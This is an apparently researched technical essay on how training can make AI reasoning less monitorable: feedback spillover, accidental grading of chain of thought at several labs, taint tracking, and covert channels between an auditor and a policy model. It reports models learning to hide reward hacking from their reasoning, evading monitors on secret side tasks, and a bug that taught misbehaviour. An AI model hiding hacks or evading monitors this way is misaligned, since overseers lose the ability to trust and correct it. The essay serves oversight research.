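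Two mathematics problems have more in common than a confession and a typical answer do. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied less similar tasks. They trained copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, science, logic or programming, then compared the total weight changes. With reinforcement learning, the changes for different tasks were almost orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.00001 (1 means identical directions and 0 means orthogonal ones).

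Part of the explanation is that many reinforcement learning methods compare several responses to the same prompt and give them advantages that sum to zero, so the gradient contributions that the responses share cancel. Suppose two confessions have advantages of +1 and −1, and their gradients have inner products of 10 and 9 with the gradient of some answer. Their combined effect on that answer is proportional to 10 − 9 = 1, much smaller than the effect of either confession alone. If OpenAI's training compares confessions this way, features that good and bad confessions share, such as format, would have little influence on the answers.

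But almost orthogonal updates still affected other tasks. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised accuracy in science from 34.9% to 42.5%. Across all the tasks that a model had not trained on, accuracy rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points. An update can improve science answers without pointing in the same direction as an update from science training, so a low cosine similarity between two finished updates doesn't show that training on one task leaves the other unaffected. Fine-tuning on example answers changed the weights much more and lowered accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 5.1 points.

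Model size also matters. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted a special task into ordinary language-model training at intervals and measured how far gradients from the unrelated text pointed in the direction of that task, in a set of neurons that mattered for it. The average similarity was 0.10 in a model with 20 million weights and below 0.0001 in one with 1 billion. In the larger model, though, the similarity varied by about 0.02 in either direction, so some batches may still have affected the task.

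For a model as large as GPT-5, a single confession update probably has very little effect on a typical answer. A long training run may still have a large effect if the small changes are in the same direction. A thousand updates that each raise an answer's log-probability by 0.001 multiply its probability by about 2.7. OpenAI's experiments used relatively little computation, but Barak and colleagues want to be able to include confession training in all of the company's production reinforcement learning. The experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how much the finished method would change a model's answers.

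### Feedback spillover

Experiments on another pair of outputs, the chain of thought and the final answer, show that a reward aimed at one part of a model's text can change another part, an effect called *feedback spillover*. Researchers already knew that penalising a model's written reasoning can make the reasoning less revealing without stopping the bad behaviour, and OpenAI had proposed training only against monitors that never see the reasoning. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that the reasoning can become less revealing even with such monitors.

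Their explanation starts from the standard training update. The model writes reasoning z and then an output y. It receives a task reward T for a correct answer and a penalty P, a negative number, if the output contains something unwanted. Both depend on the output alone, but the standard method credits their sum to all the text:

Δθ = η(T + P)(g_z + g_y) = η(T g_z + P g_z + T g_y + P g_y)

The term P g_y is meant to clean up the output, but because the reasoning comes from the same weights, it also changes the log-probability of any reasoning z′ by about ηP(g_y · g_z′). This effect, called *parametric spillover*, is another case of the inner-product formula. A model that learns not to mention something in its outputs may learn not to mention it anywhere, including in its reasoning.

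The term P g_z causes *conditional spillover*, which happens because later tokens depend on earlier ones. Suppose a model is equally likely to reason openly about cheating or to leave it out of its reasoning. It mentions the cheating in its output 80% of the time after open reasoning and 20% of the time after silent reasoning. If the grader deducts one point for each mention, the average penalty is 0.8 points after open reasoning and 0.2 after silent reasoning. Training then favours silent reasoning, although the grader never reads the reasoning. If a single weight sets the log-odds of open reasoning, one step with a learning rate of 1 lowers its probability from 50% to about 46%.

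Drori and colleagues tested two remedies. *Mind and face*, an idea from Daniel Kokotajlo, uses one model (the mind) to write the reasoning and another (the face) to write the output. Training on the output then cannot change the weights that produce the reasoning. *Reward targeting* deletes the term P g_z, so the penalty no longer strengthens or weakens the reasoning tokens themselves. The two methods leave different terms in the update to the weights that write the reasoning:

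| Method | Terms that remain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | T g_z + P g_z + T g_y + P g_y |
| Mind and face | T g_z + P g_z |
| Reward targeting | T g_z + T g_y + P g_y |
| Both | T g_z |

Even the combination falls short of noninterference. The penalty no longer appears in the mind's update, but it can still affect that update through the task reward T. T depends on the output, which is written by the face that the penalty has trained. If the face learns to leave out something the task requires, T falls, and the mind learns from the lower reward.

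### Three tests of spillover

Drori and colleagues tested this in three settings, averaging ten runs of each variant. In each setting, they penalised something in the output and then looked for the same thing in the reasoning, without training on what they found.

In the first, Qwen3-8B solved puzzles and submitted each answer by running a short program that checked it. The researchers randomised the correct answers, so the only reliable way to find them was to read the program's code. When they penalised the word "verifier" in the output, it almost disappeared from the reasoning as well, though the model still nearly always submitted the right answer. With both remedies, the word appeared in about 85% of the reasoning, and the training reward stayed close to its maximum.

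They repeated the test with a language model that penalised any mention of reading the code. The reasoning mentioned this in about 17% of cases without the penalty, 6% with it, and 21% with the penalty and both remedies. The remedies also gave a higher training reward than the penalty alone, at about 0.53 compared with 0.45.

In the next setting, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and received a penalty for writing the full derivative in its output. The full derivative disappeared from its reasoning too. Using both remedies brought most of it back with almost no loss of reward.

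The remedies were much less successful when Qwen3-4B answered questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. The researchers again randomised the correct answers and gave them away in the hints, and a language model penalised outputs that mentioned the hint. The policy still took its answers from the hints but mentioned them much less often in its reasoning. Both remedies together restored the mentions, but the training reward fell almost to zero. Each remedy alone also preserved the mentions, with a smaller drop in reward. The paper's abstract describes the remedies as a *Pareto improvement* (a gain on one measure without a loss on the other), which was true in two of the three settings.

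Some of these results are stronger evidence of concealment than others. A model penalized for using a particular phrase may express the same thing in other words. In preliminary experiments with a penalty on "ground truth", the model usually wrote "the answer" instead, and a human reader would still have understood what it was doing. When a language model applied the penalty, the penalized model at first wrote openly in its reasoning that the code contained the answer. In later reasoning it worked through the puzzle again as if it had never seen the code, so an auditor would lose information that the earlier reasoning had provided.

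The researchers also limit their claim to things the model did not need to write down to succeed. Their results do not contradict earlier findings that reasoning tends to stay informative when the task requires it. All the models were fairly small, and the penalties were artificial.

Reasoning can also be uninformative when training includes no penalty. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models with rewards that contradicted the stated task. In one test, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded outputs that exceeded it. Across three tasks, the trained models exploited the faulty reward 87% of the time, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning caught only 18% of these cases on average. In the word-limit test, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit,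 even when the output was three times too long. A low detection rate therefore doesn't prove spillover. Drori and colleagues' runs without a penalty are essential because they show how much the reasoning revealed before the penalty had any effect.

### Spillover from confessions to answers

A confession follows an answer as an output follows reasoning, so the same analysis applies. Like reward targeting, OpenAI's rule removes the conditional route by not applying the confession's reward to the answer's tokens. The parametric route remains, through the shared weights, because confessions have no equivalent of mind and face or of the adapter in Split Personality Training.

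The parametric route may matter less here than it did in the experiments by Drori and colleagues. Their penalty rewarded silence about a particular behaviour, and the silence spread. Confessions are rewarded for openness, so if anything spreads, it may be openness. A model that has practised listing its instructions and checking each one might also follow them better. Training on mathematics improved performance in science, which shows that such transfer can be helpful. The rule also removes the policy's most obvious reason to hide misconduct, since an admission never lowers the reward for the answer.

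However, the rule does not guarantee that the influence is helpful. Learning to write "I rigged the test" could make a model more careful about tests, or it could make the model more likely to rig them. The sign of the inner product determines whether an answer becomes more or less likely, and the developers do not choose that sign. Even a helpful influence complicates the audit, because the confessions then describe a policy that confession training has helped to shape. Finding out how the model would have behaved without the auditor requires a second model.

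OpenAI trained a control model in the same way but without confessions, as a paired-run test requires. Comparing the two models' answers would measure the total influence of confession training on whichever answers the researchers chose to test. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the later post by Barak and colleagues gives a figure for how those answers differed.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of individual updates by recording the log-probabilities of a fixed set of responses before and after each update, because computing the inner products directly takes an enormous amount of compute for large models. The set contained four responses from the original model for each training problem. A developer could do the same with ordinary answers and an update based only on confessions, to see which answers became more likely and by how much. Even if none of their probabilities changed,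 those of answers outside the set might have.

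## Training runs in which the separation failed

In 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each described training runs in which a grader had access to reasoning that was not supposed to affect the reward. The causes were ordinary software bugs, and some persisted through the training of several models.

### The rule against rewarding reasoning

A chain of thought is useful evidence because a model that intends to cheat often writes down its plan. Some developers therefore let monitors read the reasoning but don't let the reward depend on it. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn, who studies scheming in AI models, gives the usual reason: grading the reasoning risks teaching the model to trick the grader. His team based its reinforcement learning rewards on actions alone, but he concedes that an earlier stage of fine-tuning on examples still put some pressure on the reasoning.

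For a prompt x, an answer y and any two pieces of reasoning z and z′, the rule is:

R(x, y, z) = R(x, y, z′)

A grader that reads the model's reasoning is an auditor, so its score must not reach the policy through the reward. This is a noninterference condition on the reward function, and it requires information to flow only from the model to the auditor.

The formula holds the answer fixed because reasoning is supposed to affect the reward through the answer. The rule forbids only rewards that depend on the reasoning in any other way, so it still permits much indirect pressure on the reasoning, including feedback spillover.

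Suppose a model submits the same rigged code twice and mentions the rigging in its reasoning only the first time. A grader that receives only the code gives both attempts a reward of 1. A grader that also receives the reasoning gives the first attempt 0 and the second 1. Subtracting the second grader's average reward of 0.5 leaves the first attempt with an advantage of −0.5 and the second with +0.5. The update makes the model less likely to mention the rigging, while the two attempts' effects on how likely it is to rig the code roughly cancel.

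### Anthropic's repeated leaks

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) states that Anthropic does not train against monitors that read reasoning or activations, with two exceptions. First, filters with access to the reasoning helped select some fine-tuning data from earlier models' transcripts. Second, a technical error gave the reward code in some training environments access to the reasoning. In some cases, that code included preference models, which estimate the response people would prefer.

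The error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected episodes all involved office work, graphical interfaces, or a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic had already found a separate error in Opus 4.6's training, which exposed the model's reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic disclosed this error in the model's system card. Graders had also seen the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether its staff should prevent this.

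Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) added to the list. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimates of how many training episodes had leaked reasoning. The last column below gives the chance that a check of 100 random episodes would include at least one leak.

| Model | Episodes with leaked reasoning | Chance that 100 samples include a leak |
|---|---|---|
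| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

Mowshowitz describes the estimates as lower bounds. The August figure for Mythos Preview is below April's 8%, perhaps because the August figures count only episodes that Anthropic later trained on. Anthropic had believed that almost all the leaks were gone until it found more through further analysis. By these estimates, some leakage persisted in every model from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

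New controls are meant to bring the share of episodes with a leak below 0.1%, according to a news summary on the brokerage site Webull. At 0.1%, a check of 100 episodes would have about a 10% chance of including a leak, and a check would need about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance.

All these estimates are Anthropic's own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they had only the report to work from.

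### A lesson in self-reporting that taught misbehaviour

The August report also describes a failure in self-report training. Anthropic had built a dataset to teach a model to admit misbehaviour. Each example contained misbehaviour that was already written into the model's side of the conversation, followed by an honest report of it. In this kind of training, the loss is a weighted sum over the model's turns:

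L = −Σ wᵢ log π(turnᵢ)

According to the report Mowshowitz quotes, a bug gave every turn a training weight of 1, so the model learned to misbehave as well as to confess. The misbehaviour should have had a weight of 0, so that the model would read it without learning to produce it, and the confession should have had a weight of 1.

The resulting model was worse on measures of harmlessness and sycophancy. It was also about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable stage to continue misbehaviour that someone had written into its turn. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic restarted training from a point before the faulty dataset to produce Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Restarting was practical because the error came early.

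### Google's run with visible reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has the clearest evidence of what such a leak can do, from the small non-production run mentioned earlier. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the reasoning in that run. According to the passage that Cheng quotes, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% in the same run.

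If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, these figures imply that for every 100 hacks at the start (89 open and 11 silent), there were 126 by the end (about 80 open and 46 silent). Silent hacks had quadrupled, while open ones had fallen by only a tenth. Anyone who judged the run by the words in the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was hacking more.

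In Google's comparison run, the model still wrote its reasoning but the grader could not see it, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. If the runs were otherwise alike, spillover from graded outputs would have affected both, so it can't explain the difference. The comparison is therefore good evidence that grading the reasoning made the model mention its hacks less, although the runs were "comparable" rather than identical, so some other difference may have contributed. It is weaker evidence about the 26% rise in hacking features, because the quoted result covers only what the model wrote about hacking.

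Models can learn to hack silently for other reasons. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an experiment with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original token probabilities. The model still learned to hack, but its reasoning presented the work as an honest attempt at the problem. A high rate of silent hacking is therefore not enough to show that there is a leak in the reward.

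### The effects on released models

In April, Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected the reasoning of its own model, Mythos Preview. In one reassuring test, replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance, so the model did not seem to be hiding useful information in its choice of words.

A more worrying result came from SHADE-Arena, in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed that the leak had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor, although it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors,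 which could explain some or all of the rise in its success rate. Separating the two causes would require training a second Mythos Preview without the leak.

OpenAI came closer to such a comparison. It built a system to detect graded reasoning, ran it on past training runs and found several affected models. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability but does not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* puts the affected share at 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI did not repeat that model's training. It did repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and the monitorability score did not change.

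OpenAI also compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. Redwood Research points out that such graders might disagree 3% of the time anyway, which could hide a 1% effect of seeing the reasoning. Redwood guesses that the run contained ten trillion tokens. If so, a 1% effect on 1.5% of it would still cover 1.5 billion tokens, which might be more reinforcement learning than most published experiments on this question have used.

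Redwood's review also considers a narrower kind of damage. If the model mentioned a harmful goal in one in a thousand affected episodes, and the grader gave those episodes a lower reward, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal. Its reasoning on every other subject could stay the same, so a general monitorability score would not change. Redwood considers this unlikely, at perhaps 3%, and says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the leak had raised about deploying the affected models.

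### Labels at the reward function

Taint tracking, with the reasoning as the source and the reward as the sink, could have caught these leaks before they affected any weights. When an episode ends, the software labels the reasoning text. If the reward code copies the whole transcript into a grader's prompt, the label carries over to the prompt, the grader's score and the reward. A check just before the optimiser can then reject the episode and identify the environment it came from. Because the check covers every episode, it could catch a leak that affects 0.01% of episodes as easily as one that affects 8%.

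The model computes its answer from its reasoning, so a tracker that strictly followed the usual propagation rules would label every answer and reject every reward. Developers would have to make an exception and declassify the answer, which would make the label depend on where text appears rather than on what it contains. If the model does some of its thinking in the answer, graders can then reward or penalise that thinking without triggering an alarm. Redwood Research suspects that this happens with Anthropic's models and has shaped their reasoning more than the accidental leaks did.

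Labels can also disappear on the way to the reward function:

- A language model may summarise the transcript for the grader. The summary can reveal what the reasoning said without copying a word of it, so a tool that follows only copied text would treat it as clean. The safe rule is to give a model's output every label on its input.
- Software may reformat the transcript as plain text. This can remove the field names that separate reasoning from answer, and the labels along with them.
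- A grader may call another grader and receive only a number. If the second grader saw the reasoning, the number depends on it, but the first grader has no way to tell unless the reply includes a label.

A safer default is to treat any unlabeled text or score as if it came from the reasoning. A missing label would then stop training instead of letting the leak through.

Labels within one run would still miss influence that arrives through older data. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of previous models, which had learned from earlier ones. Anthropic says this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. To trace that influence, the labels would have to stay on stored transcripts from one generation of models to the next.

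Redwood Research proposes a paired-run test of the reward function that does not need labels. A tester takes random episodes, changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes. The test can find a leak through a summary or a chain of graders even if nobody knows the route. But a grader's scores may vary from one run to the next, and that variation can hide a small effect. A label would still flag the connection.

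### Whether the process was adequate

Redwood mainly criticizes Anthropic for not catching the larger error much sooner. It estimates that noticing the problem during the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few person-hours, for example by reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received. It also estimates that building a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood speculates that many teams were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for keeping the reasoning out of every team's rewards.

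The 100-sample check would very probably have caught the error in Mythos Preview. It would have had only an 18% chance of including a leak from Opus 4.6, where Anthropic later estimated that 0.2% of episodes were affected. Automatic checks on every episode would have been more reliable.

Redwood Research also says that these incidents aren't representative of Anthropic's safety work as a whole, because the company's risk assessment did not rely much on readable reasoning. Anthropic wrote in April that its errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". The August figures strengthen the criticism, because the estimated share for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was ten times that for Opus 4.8, and Anthropic had already been wrong to think it had removed nearly all the leaks.

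## Covert channels between auditor and policy

The leaks at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI passed through the reward. An auditor can still change the policy even if its verdicts never reach the reward and its gradients never reach the policy's weights, because the two usually share other machinery. For example, the same program may train both, or the same server may run them. Computer security researchers call leakage paths through shared machinery *covert channels* and have studied them since the 1970s.

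### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who must give data to someone else's program and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Even without access to files or messages, the program could leak the data by alternating between heavy computation and heavy disk use. A second program could decode the pattern by measuring how fast the computer was running.

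Lampson divided possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are files and other memory that the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels carry something the owner is supposed to receive, such as a bill, whose amount could encode other data. Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on the computer's speed.

Later researchers also counted the hidden use of storage as a covert channel. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, divides covert channels into two kinds. In a *storage channel*, one process changes a stored value and another reads it. In a *timing channel*, one process changes how long something takes, and another measures the delay against a clock. Gligor sees no fundamental difference between the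 two in theory but keeps the categories to match the government's security criteria.

Covert channels matter for integrity as well as secrecy. In one of Gligor's examples, a program that prints cheques should take instructions only from trusted users. If it contains hidden malicious code, an untrusted user could send that code instructions through a covert channel and make the program print cheques for questionable reasons. Here the auditor corresponds to the untrusted user and the policy to the cheque program.

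### Channels and unintended couplings

Someone uses the channel on purpose in all these examples. Kemmerer (1983), in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, lists what a storage channel needs:

- the sender and receiver have access to the same attribute of a shared resource;
- the sender can make the attribute change;
- the receiver can detect the change;
- the two have some way to start communicating and to keep events in order.

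The last condition requires the sender and receiver to cooperate. An auditor and a policy built from the same weights might be able to do so, since they could interpret a signal in the same way. But one-way flow can also fail without cooperation if the auditor changes a shared value that the policy's computation depends on. Such a path is an unintended *coupling*, and it may exist in software that has no bugs. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes even exploitable channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly.

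### Kemmerer's matrix

Kemmerer's method is a systematic way to search for channels. The analyst makes a table with a row for each attribute of each shared resource and a column for each operation the system can perform. Each cell records whether the operation reads the attribute, modifies it, or both. Any attribute that one party can modify and the other can read is a possible channel.

The analyst then adds indirect reads. If an operation reads a value that was computed from a second value, it indirectly reads the second value too. The analyst repeats this step until it adds nothing new. For example, an auditor's loss may affect the total size of a training update, which affects the policy's weights, which affect its answers. The finished table then shows that every later answer indirectly reads the auditor's loss.

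The result of a covert channel analysis depends on how well the system is described. The National Computer Security Center's guide compares two analyses of three internal variables in an operating system called Secure Xenix. A table based on the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. An automated tool found all of them in the source code. An analysis of training software should therefore cover the code as well as the documentation. Automated tools can also report false flows. According to the guide, one reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false.

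### Ten resources that an auditor may share

Suppose an auditor has its own weights and reads the policy's activations through a stop-gradient. It trains alongside the policy and later reviews the policy's answers on the same server. The table simplifies Kemmerer's layout to show only how the auditor could affect the policy. It leaves out people, such as a developer who uses the auditor's verdicts to choose which saved version of the model to release.

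| Shared resource | How the auditor changes it | How the change reaches the policy | How to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | Its gradient adds to the total size | The software shrinks the policy's update too | Clip the two sets of weights separately |
| Mixed-precision loss scaling | Its gradient becomes too large to store | The policy misses an update or gets a new scale factor | Use a separate scale factor and overflow check for each |
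| Optimiser state | Its loss alters a shared learning rate, or its old gradients remain in running averages | The policy takes a different step | Use separate optimisers and clear old averages |
| Normalisation statistics | Its examples shift the running averages | The policy's layers rescale activations with those averages | Freeze the averages during audit passes |
| Random-number state | It draws from the shared generator | The policy gets different random numbers | Give the auditor its own generator |
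| Batch composition | Its requests change the batch size | The policy's results round differently | Use a separate server or batch-invariant routines |
| Key-value cache | It adds, replaces or displaces entries | The policy reads altered entries or recomputes missing ones | Use a separate cache |
| Adapter merging | Merging and unmerging leave rounding errors | The policy runs on slightly different weights | Keep the adapter separate or reload the original weights |
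| Conversation history | Its review enters a transcript, log or file | The policy reads the review | Store reviews where the policy and its tools cannot reach them |
| Latency | Its work delays the policy | The policy sees a later time or reaches a time limit | Remove clocks or keep to a fixed schedule |

Latency is a timing channel, and most of the others are storage channels. Batch composition has features of both, because request timing determines which requests the server processes together. A system may not have all ten channels, depending on its settings. For example, clipping has no effect if gradients never reach the threshold.

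### How clipping changes the policy's update

Gradient clipping limits the size of each update so that one unusual batch of training data can't move the weights too far. The size of a gradient is its *norm*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds a threshold, the software multiplies the whole gradient by the threshold divided by the norm.

Suppose the policy's gradient has norm 3, the auditor's has norm 4 and the threshold is 1. If the software clips the policy's gradient alone, it comes out with norm 1. If the software clips both together, their total norm is:

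√(3² + 4²) = 5

The software then multiplies both gradients by 1/5, which reduces the norm of the policy's gradient to 0.6. The gradient's direction is unchanged and no audit gradient has reached a policy weight, but under plain gradient descent the policy's update is 40% smaller than it would be without the auditor.

Joint clipping can also shrink an update that did not need clipping. With a threshold of 4, the policy's gradient would keep its norm of 3 if clipped separately, but joint clipping would reduce it to 2.4. With a threshold of 6, the auditor would have no effect on it.

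The reduction could depend on the policy's behaviour. Suppose the auditor finds rigged code hard to judge, so its gradient has norm 4 on rigged batches and close to 0 on honest ones. With a clipping threshold of 1 and a policy gradient of norm 3, the policy's clipped gradient would be 40% smaller on rigged batches than on honest ones. The auditor would in effect be reweighting the policy's training data, although nobody used its verdicts as a reward.

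Some optimisers would weaken this effect because they divide each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which largely cancels a constant reduction. But a reduction that varies between batches still changes how much the policy learns from each. Clipping the gradients for the two sets of weights separately removes the coupling and adds almost no computation.

### Other couplings during training

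Software that trains a model with 16-bit numbers often uses loss scaling, because some 16-bit formats round very small gradients to zero. The software multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor. If a gradient becomes too large to store, the software typically skips the update and lowers the factor. If the auditor and policy share an overflow check, one oversized audit gradient can therefore cancel the policy's update for that step. If they have separate checks but share the factor, the policy keeps its update, but the lower factor may change how some of its smallest gradients round.

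Optimisers usually keep running averages for each weight, so an auditor with separate weights doesn't affect the policy's averages. A learning-rate schedule can still connect the two if it reduces the step size when their combined loss stops falling. Old audit gradients can also keep moving the policy's weights after developers add a stop-gradient partway through a run. If the optimiser carries 90% of its previous movement into each new step, the later movements caused by an audit gradient from just before the change will add up to nine times the original one (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …). To prevent this, the developers would have to clear the running averages when they add the stop-gradient.

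Running the auditor's examples through the policy's layers can change the policy even when its weights are frozen. This can happen in networks that use *batch normalisation*, which rescales activations using averages over many examples. The software updates those averages during the forward pass, without any gradient. Most language models avoid this problem because they normalise each token separately.

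### Merging and unmerging an adapter

Some serving software adds an adapter's changes to the base weights to save computation, then subtracts them when it needs the original model. The subtraction may not restore the weights exactly, because computers round numbers. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and the adapter adds 0.004 to a weight of 1.00, the sum rounds to 1.00. Subtracting 0.004 then gives 0.996.

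Real formats keep more precision than this, but the same error can occur whenever the adapter's change is small compared with the weight. The auditor would then have changed the policy's weights despite training only its own. Adding the adapter's output separately or reloading the original weights after each review avoids the problem.

### Why an answer can depend on its batch

Servers process several requests together in a *batch* because this uses the hardware more efficiently. Mathematically, each request's result should not depend on the others. In practice, computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example:

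(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Many of the routines that run a language model split up long sums differently depending on the batch size, which can change the rounding. A request can therefore get slightly different results when it runs with others than when it runs alone, even though the content of the other requests does not affect it. If the auditor sends its reviews to the server that runs the policy, each review can change the batch size and so the rounding in the policy's answers.

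Thinking Machines gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token. The 1,000 texts should have been identical, but there were 80 different versions. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the team used *batch-invariant* routines, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

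*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that varying the batch size changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens across five models, counting only tokens before the first difference in each answer. The rate was 0.48% for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems. If every token had that chance of changing, batch size would alter about 38% of 100-token answers and 91% of 500-token answers. The real shares may differ because the changes are concentrated where two tokens are almost equally probable.

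Developers can avoid this dependence in several ways:

- A separate server for the auditor keeps its reviews out of the policy's batches. The policy's answers may still vary with other users' traffic, but not because of the auditor.
- Batch-invariant routines make the batch size irrelevant but slow the server down. In Thinking Machines' test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds by default and 42 seconds with the better of two batch-invariant versions. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, also fixed the order of additions. In their tests, the results of a model's main matrix calculations were identical at every batch size they tried, up to 64.
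- Padding keeps the shape of the computation constant. *CoRun* (2026) describes a system that handles incoming prompts one at a time and then generates tokens in batches of a standard shape.
- Checking finds the tokens that changed. *LLM-42* (2026) objects that batch-invariant routines can slow every request in a batch when only one needs a reproducible answer. Its alternative runs the fast routines and checks their tokens against a reproducible calculation. Chu and colleagues checked only the tokens where the top two candidates were close. For Llama-3.1-8B, that meant checking 18.56% of tokens, and the answers no longer varied with batch size in their tests.

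### Reusing or recomputing the cache

An auditor can change the policy's next answer without altering any entry in the key-value cache, by affecting whether the server reuses the policy's entries. If a long review fills the cache and pushes out the policy's entries, the server has to recompute them, and the new values may differ because of rounding.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) measured this effect without an auditor. A model carried out 80 tasks, each with several rounds of tool use. Patodiya ran one request at a time and had the model always choose the most probable token, so neither batch size nor random sampling could affect the results. Without reuse between requests, repeated runs produced identical tokens. With reuse, the model's behaviour differed from the recomputed version in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with 4-bit weights.

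The serving program in these tests, llama.cpp, keeps a second cache of whole conversations. The contents of this cache depend on earlier requests, and with the default settings between 20.0% and 28.7% of tasks changed from one run to the next, depending on the order of the tasks. If an auditor used the same server, its reviews would be among those requests. Giving the auditor a separate cache prevents its reviews from affecting the policy's cache, provided the auditor's cache doesn't take memory from the policy's.

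### When the policy can tell the time

A delay affects the policy only if something in its input or surroundings depends on time. An AI agent may read timestamps or lose access to a tool that has a time limit. Even a plain chatbot may receive the date. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 includes the date, so the model's prompts changed when tests ran past midnight. The date change alone altered the outputs for up to 37.6% of prompts in comparisons that would otherwise have shown no differences. An auditor that delayed the policy past midnight could have the same effect.

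Lampson's remedy for such channels is to fix the program's visible use of the computer in advance and enforce it, slowing the program down if necessary. For an auditor, the server could reserve the same amount of time after every answer, whether or not a review takes place. Another option is to make clocks unreliable. The National Computer Security Center's guide describes "fuzzy time", which randomises the relation between a program's clock and real time. It slowed one computer by only 5% to 6%.

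### How much a channel can carry

The *capacity* of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information without error, in bits per second. If N(t) is the number of different messages that a sender can transmit in t seconds, the capacity is:

C = lim (log₂ N(t)) / t as t → ∞

Suppose sending a 0 takes one second and sending a 1 takes two. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that take exactly t seconds to send. Each message starts with a 0 or a 1, so N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2). N(t) grows by a factor of about 1.618 per second, which gives a capacity of log₂ 1.618, or 0.69 bits per second. A quicker estimate assumes equal numbers of 0s and 1s, which take an average of 1.5 seconds each and give 0.67 bits per second.

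The guide applies both methods to channels in Secure Xenix. One channel, in which the sender either filled a system table or left space in it, had a capacity of about 48 bits per second. Another, in which the sender made a directory empty or non-empty, had a capacity of about 0.5 bits per second. These figures assume that no other program is running. Other programs could reduce a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but an analyst can't rely on them to be running. If several channels work in parallel, the guide adds their capacities.

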